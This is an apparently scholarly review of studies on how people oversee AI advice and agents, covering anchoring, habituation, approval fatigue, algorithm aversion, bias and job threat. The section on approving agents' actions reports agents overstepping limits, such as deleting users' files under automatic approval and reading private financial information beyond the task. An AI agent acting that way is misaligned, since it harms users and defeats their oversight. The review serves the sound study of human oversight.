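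The most direct way to reduce anchoring is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI from influencing their first answer, but it can still lead them to a wrong final answer, and the extra step uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. In comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposes three other measures, which the mammography experiment did not test: showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions.

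### Confidence from early success

The AI's first ten suggestions in the mammography experiment were all correct, which may have made its later errors harder to catch. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time would give ten correct answers in a row only about 3% of the time. Radiologists who recognised that these answers were correct therefore had good reason to think the system was better than it was. But all the radiologists saw the same good start, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. In the emissions experiment, which did vary the start, early errors had no lasting effect.

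*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files and web services.) The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments reviewers wrote on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

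Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers grew used to the agents and inspected their code less. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, since the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Shorter submissions might have been easier to approve, but the agents' submissions did not get shorter.

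The researchers acknowledge a serious alternative explanation, that the agents got better. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no independent measure of code quality. The drop in comments could reflect better code, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. Without knowing which submissions contained defects, we cannot tell whether *u*, the share of errors that reviewers accept, went up.

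Confidence based on a good record is sensible if the record is accurate and the system stays the same. It becomes a problem when reviewers never learn about the errors they missed, because each missed error looks like another success. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rates have changed alongside data on defects found later, and adding a second inspection when someone has approved a long run of submissions. Both would provide some of the feedback that made participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments rely less on an unhelpful AI.

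### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many agents stop during a task to ask permission for actions such as running a command or deleting a file. The user has to judge each action, often while doing something else. If an agent asks 200 times in a session and each request takes 20 seconds to consider, the user spends more than an hour on approvals.

Some users respond by turning the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Paying closer attention would not help a user who cannot tell from the request what the action will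 do.

People who carefully check an agent's finished work may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who were not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

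The developers were describing their own habits, the sample does not represent the profession, and an action approved without close review may be harmless. But the answers fit the idea that supervision is tiring. Half of the respondents said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very demanding. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

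People who check fewer of an agent's individual actions can still oversee it in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that the developers studied did little real-time monitoring. Some focused instead on configuring the agent beforehand to prevent known mistakes.

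Reducing the number of requests did not work as a remedy in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private financial information, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second left the decisions to an AI model. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

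The standing rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, yet the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than in the group that considered every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. In this group, 148 excessive actions (about 60%) went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Some may have been happy with the extra action, since going beyond a request is not always harmful. The three designs also differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment why fewer requests led to more approvals. One possibility is that people who had written rules felt already protected.

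Other remedies rely less on the user's attention when approving an action. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions users could limit, observe or undo. A mistaken approval does less harm if users can undo the action, although some actions, such as sending an email or exposing a password, are hard to reverse.

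## Why reviewers reject good advice or accept only what suits them

Reviewers also reject advice they would do better to accept. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the 85%-accurate AI too often, although they knew how accurate it was. One long-standing explanation is that people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's.

### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this explanation in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) with 361 people who played a business school admissions officer. Participants received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had later ranked among classmates. They could earn $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether to use their own predictions or a statistical model's for all ten.

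The researchers varied what participants had seen before they chose. Some watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Anyone who made or watched predictions also learned the true results.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely than others to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. This cost them money, since the model's predictions would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for participants' own. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

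Participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and guessing the 50th percentile every time would have given an average error of about 25, assuming the applicants' true ranks were evenly spread. But participants' own predictions were off by about 27, so they had even less reason to rely on their own. Seeing a model's results made people less likely to choose it even when the model was much better. In an online experiment with 1,036 people, the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, and participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

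### Why other experiments find the opposite

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The finding comes from different situations than algorithm aversion, which it seems to contradict.

One difference is whether people have seen the algorithm fail. In the admissions experiment, participants who had seen no predictions were also more confident in the model than in themselves. They lost that preference after learning how far off the model's predictions were. Reviewers who seldom find out whether a recommendation was right may therefore never develop this kind of aversion.

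It also matters whose judgement the algorithm would replace. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between a model's predictions and another person's. People bet on the model more often than in a separate experiment where the alternative was their own judgement, though a comparison across experiments is only suggestive. The result fits earlier research cited in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), in which the preference for algorithmic advice weakened among people with expertise in the subject. Both findings may apply to reviewers, who usually have some expertise and a judgement of their own to defend.

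Whether people accept an algorithm's advice may also depend on whether they can change it. Participants in the 2015 experiments had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reviewers may therefore accept a system they would otherwise reject if they can change individual recommendations. However, this also lets them replace correct recommendations with wrong ones.

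Finally, the two lines of research use different standards. Studies of appreciation usually compare AI advice with human advice, whereas a study of oversight needs to compare people's reliance with the amount that would lead to the best decisions. People can therefore rely on an AI more than on a colleague and still rely on it too little.

### Thinking the AI is worse, or disliking it

A reviewer who rejects good AI advice may believe that AI is less accurate than people. Another may accept that it is equally accurate and still dislike approving its work. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, calls these belief-based and preference-based partiality and proposes a way to tell them apart. In the model, a person judges an answer by combining two things: what they expect from its source and what they can tell from the answer itself. The penalty they apply to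 an AI's answer, compared with an identical human answer, is

*w* × (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>A</sub>) + (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>).

Here *μ*<sub>H</sub> and *μ*<sub>A</sub> are the quality the person expects from humans and from AI before reading the answer, and *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>A</sub> are the discomfort of approving an answer from each. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much the person relies on these expectations, and it shrinks as the answer becomes easier to check.

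Suppose a reviewer rates answers out of ten, expects 7 from a human and 5 from an AI, and takes off another half point because they dislike approving an AI's work. If the answer is hard to check and the reviewer's expectations have a weight *w* of 0.5, the AI's answer loses 1.5 points. If it is easy to check and *w* is 0.1, it loses 0.7. If the answer is perfectly clear, it loses only the half point for dislike. Better evidence therefore reduces rejection caused by low expectations of AI, but not rejection caused by dislike.

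Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in the United Kingdom, who judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each right judgement. Some participants read that economists had written the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source, but the answers were the same. Half the participants saw questions with a clear mathematical solution, and half saw policy questions that called for judgement. Belief-based aversion should appear mainly on the policy questions, while preference-based aversion should appear on both.

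Antoniou scored each participant as the number of answers they marked correct minus the number they marked incorrect. The economists' label raised this score by 0.26 on the policy questions and lowered it by 0.12 on the mathematical questions, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

However, the experiment is weak evidence that aversion is absent. It had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect on the policy questions. Antoniou found the two labels equivalent on the mathematical questions, but the test counted differences of up to 1.5 points as equivalent. Changing one verdict moves the score by two points, so the test could rule out only an effect larger than three-quarters of a verdict per person. The comparison between the two kinds of question also has a problem. Participants judged 1.18 more answers correctly on the policy questions, which suggests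 that the mathematical answers, though supposedly clear, were harder to check.

The labels made no difference on average, but participants who said they trusted algorithms more approved more of the AI-labelled answers. A second measure of trust, based on six specific tasks, did not predict approval. Distinguishing belief from dislike is still useful because they call for different remedies. An accurate record of the AI's performance might correct a mistaken belief but would do little for a reviewer who dislikes AI or fears looking dependent on it.

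### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Reviewers can also undervalue AI advice without thinking poorly of it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various conditions visible on a chest X-ray. They saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

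The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have done better than 86% of them, so using both could have improved accuracy. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

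The average concealed gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model much like Kong and colleagues' model of trust, but with a weight on each source of evidence:

final judgement = *d* × *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> + *b* × *ℓ*<sub>A</sub>,

where *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> are again the human's and the AI's evidence. A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have weights of 1, provided that *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> included only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates were 0.88 for *d* and 0.26 for *b*. The second figure is close to Kong and colleagues' estimate for crowdworkers.

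Underweighting good advice wastes some of its value, but it can't by itself explain why the AI sometimes made decisions worse. A radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best estimate. The harm came from a second mistake, correlation neglect, in which the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

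Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI then puts it at 30%. If the AI usually gives about 50% for X-rays that look this suspicious, its lower figure is a reason to lower the estimate. But a radiologist who ignores the overlap compares 30% with the 10% of patients who have the condition, and takes it as new evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, this radiologist's estimate rises from 50% to about 59%. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists also raised their estimates on average, though they should have lowered them.

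The estimated weights come from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI, and individuals differed. About 48% became more accurate with the AI's help. Few had a poor opinion of it, with only 16% thinking it inaccurate and 13% thinking it unlikely to be useful in practice. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They seem to have struggled to work out what the AI's prediction added to what they already knew, and a more favourable opinion of AI would not solve that. Raising *b* without correcting the double counting would make their mistaken adjustments larger as well as their good ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

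### Low ratings for advice that people follow anyway

A radiologist's opinion of AI advice can also have little to do with how they use it. Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half the participants read that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

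The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label. The drop was about half as large as the drop for wrong advice. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly between the labels. In both groups, diagnoses were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI therefore did not detectably protect them from wrong advice labeled as AI. It also did not stop them from benefiting when the advice was right.

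As in the mammography experiment, nobody read the cases without advice. However, the doctors accepted wrong advice from a supposed colleague as well as from AI, which suggests that the problem is not specific to AI.

Gaube and colleagues also report that individuals varied widely in how susceptible they were to wrong advice. About 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. But two cases are too few to classify individual doctors as susceptible or resistant. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about a quarter would be wrong both times and a quarter would be right both times, which is close to what happened.

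### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following AI advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. To demonstrate it, researchers must show that the advice itself has more effect when it matches those beliefs, because agreement with the advice is not evidence on its own. They can do this by comparing decisions made with and without advice, or by giving the same advice about different people.

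In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands and published in 2023, participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority (described in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). Participants showed no general tendency to defer to the algorithm, and the stereotype had a similar influence when a human expert made the assessment.

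That result came from members of the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm with discriminatory effects to look for fraud in childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments are not evidence that officials in general follow advice selectively.

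Stereotypes may also affect whether people notice that a system is biased. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people select job applicants using scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Participants who received scores biased against applicants from an ethnic minority changed them more often than participants who received unbiased scores, yet when the researchers asked directly, about 60% had not noticed the bias. People with more negative attitudes toward that minority were more likely to miss it. A questionnaire about AI would not measure these attitudes.

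### Professional reviewers and a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

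About a third of participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more cautious, as they followed the two AIs about equally often. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher overall than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

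The advice still affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. Each reviewer ignored much of the generic AI's advice, but even weak reliance on this discriminatory system was enough to change the outcome for a whole group. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it shared those preferences. Their analysis doesn't establish this. Participants said which kinds of applicants they preferred before choosing any, and these preferences predicted whom they chose. But the preferences had as much influence on people without an AI as on people with one. This suggests that the reviewers were already biased and that the AI neither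 amplified nor reduced their biases, which is different from using advice selectively.

The incentives may also have weakened people's resistance to the generic AI. Its discriminatory advice was often accurate, and it predicted applicants' performance better than the fair AI did (about 91% accuracy against 85% for jobs). Participants were paid for performance, not for fairness. Thirteen of them discussed their choices in interviews and workshops afterwards. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A reviewer told to find the best performers may not regard a biased but profitable recommendation as an error.

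### Teachers and harsh marks

Reviewers may also treat an AI's mistakes differently depending on the direction of the error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a study in which 1,339 teachers in Greece each checked a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's work. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the right mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI had.

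The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one. They call this the "grading fairness gap", although it measures accuracy and does not compare groups of students.

| Original mark | Distance from the right mark, colleague's label | Distance from the right mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

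When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The averages in the table differ by about 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction teachers made under the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is much less precise, but a combined analysis also found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

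Teachers' failure to fully correct the marks was a bigger problem than the label. The original marks were three points off, and teachers left roughly half of that error in place when the mark was harsh and more than half when it was lenient, regardless of who had supposedly given it. They had the correct answers in front of them. Under the time pressure and ambiguity of real marking, they might rely on the suggested mark more, or they might judge more independently.

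On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade students and −1.3 for how ethically acceptable they found it. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This is true of the teachers as a group, but the experiment did not test whether the most distrustful individuals corrected the AI less. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, though it is uncertain whether these groups really differed from the others.

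Goulas and colleagues have stronger evidence that teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks than for their explanation of why. They suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent, and they attribute over half of the effect to perceived ability. But teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI for both kinds of error, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after deciding on a mark, so they may have been justifying that decision.

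### Both kinds of error in one reviewer

Given these results, reviewers are unlikely to divide neatly into those who trust AI too much and those who trust it too little. The same radiologist can ignore a confident, correct prediction and move toward an uncertain, misleading one. A reviewer who follows advice selectively would make both errors in a predictable pattern.

The reviewer in the earlier worked example, who missed 40% of the AI's errors and rejected 10% of its correct recommendations, could be such a person. Suppose that half of the 1,000 recommendations match what this reviewer already expected and half contradict it, and that the AI is right 90% of the time in both halves:

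| Recommendations | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match expectations (500) | 30 of 50 | 18 of 450 | 452 |
| Contradict expectations (500) | 10 of 50 | 72 of 450 | 418 |
| All (1,000) | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 870 |

The AI alone would make 450 right decisions in each half. The reviewer barely improves on that when the advice is welcome and does considerably worse when it is not. Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical in general would help catch the 30 missed errors in the first half, but would probably add to the 72 right answers spoiled in the second. Encouraging more trust would have the opposite effects.

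An employer would therefore need to calculate the two error rates separately for each kind of recommendation and each group of people. If the recommendations a reviewer welcomes are mostly to reject applicants from a group the reviewer has a low opinion of, those applicants bear three-quarters of the missed errors, and the overall rates of 40% and 10% would not show this.

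## Fear of losing one's job or standing as an expert

People who review AI decisions may have a personal stake in how well the AI performs. Job threat is a worker's belief that AI may take their job, cut their pay or shrink their role. Identity threat is the belief that AI undermines their standing or autonomy as an expert. A worker can feel one without the other. For example, a senior radiologist with a secure job may resent having to defend a diagnosis against a machine's, while a freelance data labeler may take no special pride in the work but worry about losing the income.

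People can also like AI and still fear it. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) reports on Gallup surveys of American workers conducted between 2023 and early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their jobs would disappear within five years. Reviewers who handle AI output all day may therefore be among the more worried. By early 2026, about 19% of all workers thought AI was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a literature review that found little evidence of economy-wide job losses in most datasets by July 2026, although one study found slower wage growth in occupations more exposed to AI.

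### Three possible reactions

A reviewer who feels threatened by the AI might scrutinise it more harshly. Someone who wants to prove they are still needed has a reason to look for mistakes and reject anything doubtful. Rejecting more readily means missing fewer errors (a lower *u*) but spoiling more correct answers (a higher *o*). If the reviewer also studies each case more carefully, both rates could fall.

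Another reviewer might disengage, seeing little point in doing a job well if it is about to disappear. This person would take the easiest option, which is usually to accept the recommendation. That raises *u*. It may lower *o*, but the reviewer will choose poorly which few recommendations to reject.

The remaining possibility is showy compliance. If management is keen on AI, overriding it may look like obstruction, and a reviewer who wants to keep the job may accept recommendations they privately doubt. That raises *u* and lowers *o*, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before. (Visible reliance on AI can have career costs of its own, which would push the other way.)

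The table uses invented figures to apply these reactions to the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who checks 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them correct. The harsh and compliant reviewers keep the original reviewer's ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (a *d′* of about 1.5), while the disengaged reviewer's drops to 0.5.

| Reaction | Errors missed (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) | Override rate | Accuracy after review |
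|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40 | 90 | 15% | 87% |
| Harsher scrutiny | 24 | 180 | 26% | 80% |
| Disengagement | 87 | 45 | 6% | 87% |
| Showy compliance | 70 | 18 | 5% | 91% |

The compliant reviewer is the most accurate because the AI is right nine times out of ten, but misses 70 of the 100 errors that the review is supposed to catch. Compliant and disengaged reviewers have similar override rates, but the compliant reviewer needs to know that disagreeing is safe, while the disengaged one needs a reason to care about the result.

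No published experiment appears to have randomly varied job threat and then measured how many AI errors people caught. The evidence linking job threat to the quality of oversight is therefore indirect and comes from studies of people's plans to adopt AI, willingness to share knowledge and engagement at work.

In a simple direct test, researchers could use a task with known errors, like the emissions experiment, and tell half the participants that the AI will replace them and half that it will not. But online workers earning a couple of pounds for a task have little to lose, and frightening real employees about their jobs would be hard to justify.

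### Managers who learned about job losses

The closest experiment on job threat concerns the adoption of AI, not the review of its decisions. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,995 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three videos of about two minutes each. One summarised evidence that AI may displace workers, another covered evidence that it raises productivity, and the control video gave general facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to expand or cut back AI in their teams, and whether they would argue for more or less of it in their organisation.

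The video about displacement lowered intended adoption and advocacy by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with about half of the control group. The productivity video had no average effect, perhaps because most managers already thought well of AI, but it increased advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams seldom used AI.

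These results fit the idea that threat makes people harsher toward AI, but they do not show that reviewers would behave this way. The managers stated their intentions minutes after watching a video, and the researchers did not observe what the managers did later. The video covered displacement in general, so the managers may have been worried about their staff or the economy rather than themselves. Adopting an AI system also differs from reviewing its advice, because a manager who rejects the system loses all of its advice, while a reviewer has to separate the good advice from the bad.

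The displacement video also lowered managers' hiring expectations by about 0.2 standard deviations, and it did not make them more willing to argue for new staff or against layoffs, so they were not simply protecting workers from AI. Merritt and colleagues interpret this as a general pullback. Managers who had been planning to hire cut their AI plans the most.

The video also changed what managers believed about AI. They saw fewer benefits and more risks, and in the statistical analysis each accounted for about the same share of the drop in enthusiasm. The lower opinion of AI's benefits is odd, because a technology that can replace workers presumably does at least some of their work well. The managers may have counted job losses against the benefits, or they may have become reluctant to credit a technology they now found threatening. Reviewers with this reluctance would expect too little of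 the AI and reject more of its correct recommendations. Showing them the AI's track record might not help much, because they would have a motive to discount it.

### Keeping knowledge from the AI

Workers can also protect their jobs by limiting what an AI system learns from them. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Both described tasks that AI can perform, such as answering customers and filing expense reports, but only one explained that AI systems can learn these tasks from recordings of employees at work. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from learning how AI gets its skills rather than what it can do.

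Workers who watched the video about training were less willing to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail, accept more monitoring, or hand over work-related messages and AI prompts from their personal accounts. An index of these refusals was 35% higher than in the control group. A second index covered ways of giving the employer less useful data, such as working more slowly or avoiding monitored systems. It was 19% higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

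These answers describe what workers said they would do for their employers. The researchers also tested a real choice with the participants, who all earned money by taking surveys. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that in a 2026 version of the paper, with 971 participants, 41% of people who had learned about AI training refused to give up their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25% of the control group. In the 2025 version, which asked for permission to use that day's answers, the video reduced willingness by only about 3%. The effect was in the same direction in both versions, but its size evidently depends on what researchers ask people to give up and on what terms.

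Cullen and colleagues explain the reluctance with a model of wage bargaining, in which a firm and a worker divide whatever they gain by working together. Suppose a worker produces 100, the firm would get nothing from an empty post, and the worker would earn nothing elsewhere. If they split the gain equally, the wage is 50. Now suppose the firm has an AI that can produce 40 on its own. The worker still produces 100, but employing them adds only 60 to what the firm could have without them, and half of that is 30. The formula is

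wage = *γ* × (*θ* − *α*),

where *θ* is the worker's output, *α* is the AI's output and *γ* is the worker's share of the gain. If the AI can produce as much as the worker, the wage is zero. In the example the firm's profit rises from 50 to 70 although it produces nothing extra, because its position in the negotiation has improved.

The model has two periods, and what the worker reveals in the first period determines how good the AI is in the second. Suppose the AI can reproduce 40% of the output a worker contributes. A worker who contributes 100 then faces an AI that can produce 40, and earns 30 in the second period. A worker who contributes 75 faces an AI that can produce 30, and earns 35. If both periods matter equally, the worker gains by holding back whenever the effort of concealment costs them less than 5.

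The firm cannot write a contract that requires workers to share what they withhold, because it doesn't know what they know. But it can anticipate that they will hold back, so it will expect less output and offer lower pay in the first period. Workers can therefore earn less now because they withhold knowledge and less later because of the AI. They also have less reason to withhold knowledge if their colleagues have already taught the AI most of what it needs, because doing so then does little to protect their own wages.

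The same reasoning may apply to reviewers, although the study did not test this. When an employer trains the AI on reviewers' corrections, each correction makes the reviewer less necessary. A reviewer who understands this might hold some corrections back. They could let an error through, which raises *u* immediately. They could also fix the case without recording why, or settle it by telephone. The decision would then be right, but the AI would learn nothing from it and might repeat the mistake.

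A worried reviewer also has an incentive to record corrections, since each one is evidence that the employer still needs someone to check the AI's decisions. Whether this outweighs the incentive to withhold corrections probably depends on whether they train the system and how quickly the reviewer expects it to improve. A reviewer on a three-month contract, for example, has little reason to worry about an AI that will take two years to match their work.

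An employer could remove reviewers' motive for withholding corrections by promising not to train the AI on them, though the AI would then improve more slowly. Another option is to give workers rights over their data. About 70% of the workers who had learned about AI training liked the idea of owning their work data and being able to sell it. In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, individual ownership ends the withholding, but each sale strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the other workers, and workers can end up worse off than they would be without AI. Collective ownership avoids this problem in the model because the firm cannot use one worker's data to weaken another's bargaining position. The model leaves out disagreements among the workers who would have to bargain together.

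### Threats to professional standing

Identity threat could affect reviewers whose jobs are safe. Physicians are a natural group to study because they identify strongly with their profession. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about Sherlock, a fictional system that recommended treatments and agreed with leading panels of cancer specialists 90% of the time.

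The survey separated two kinds of identity threat. Threats to recognition concern status, such as the fear that physicians will stop being seen as experts, while threats to capabilities concern the work itself, such as the fear of having less control over medical decisions. Participants who felt either kind were more resistant to the system, meaning they did not want it to change how they worked. When the researchers included both in one analysis, only threats to capabilities directly predicted resistance. Losing control of the work seems to have mattered more than losing prestige. The loss of prestige appeared to act indirectly, by making participants feel less competent or less unique as individuals.

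The link may partly reflect overlap between the questions, since someone who fears losing control over clinical decisions will naturally agree that they don't want the system to change how they make those decisions. The students felt more threatened than the physicians, averaging 2.8 compared with 1.9 on a six-point scale of threat to the self, perhaps because experienced physicians believe they have skills that AI can't replace. But 42 physicians across many specialties are too few to say much about the profession.

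Jussupow and colleagues suggest that physicians who feel threatened might reject advice as soon as it contradicts their opinion. They also suggest that some might decide to concentrate on the personal side of medicine and hand important tasks to the AI without considering them in detail. Rejecting contradictory advice would tend to raise *o*, and careless delegation would raise *u*. The survey measured neither reaction, so it can't show which is more common.

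*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what makes people feel threatened by AI. The researchers gave 292 people in Germany, almost all medical students and only eight of them physicians, a description of a fictional system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They randomly varied whether the system explained its risk score, whether it gave detailed treatment advice and whether it required the user to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned treatment.

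The signature made participants feel more threatened. In the main analysis, it raised the threat score by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, though the simple correlation implies a smaller average difference of about 0.17 points. The average score was only 1.9, so most participants did not feel very threatened by any version. Employers often want a signature because it makes someone responsible, but this result suggests that it can also make the reviewer feel controlled. The experiment did not test whether a signature makes reviewers more careful, because participants made no diagnoses.

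In the study by Ackerhans and colleagues, explanations raised the threat score by a negligible 0.07 points overall (*p* = 0.43). The researchers conclude that explanations directly increase the sense of threat, but this is true only when they compare people with the same level of trust in the system. Explanations also increased trust by about half a point, and people with more trust felt less threatened, which offset most of the increase. The overall effect is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to provide explanations, and it gives no reason to withhold them.

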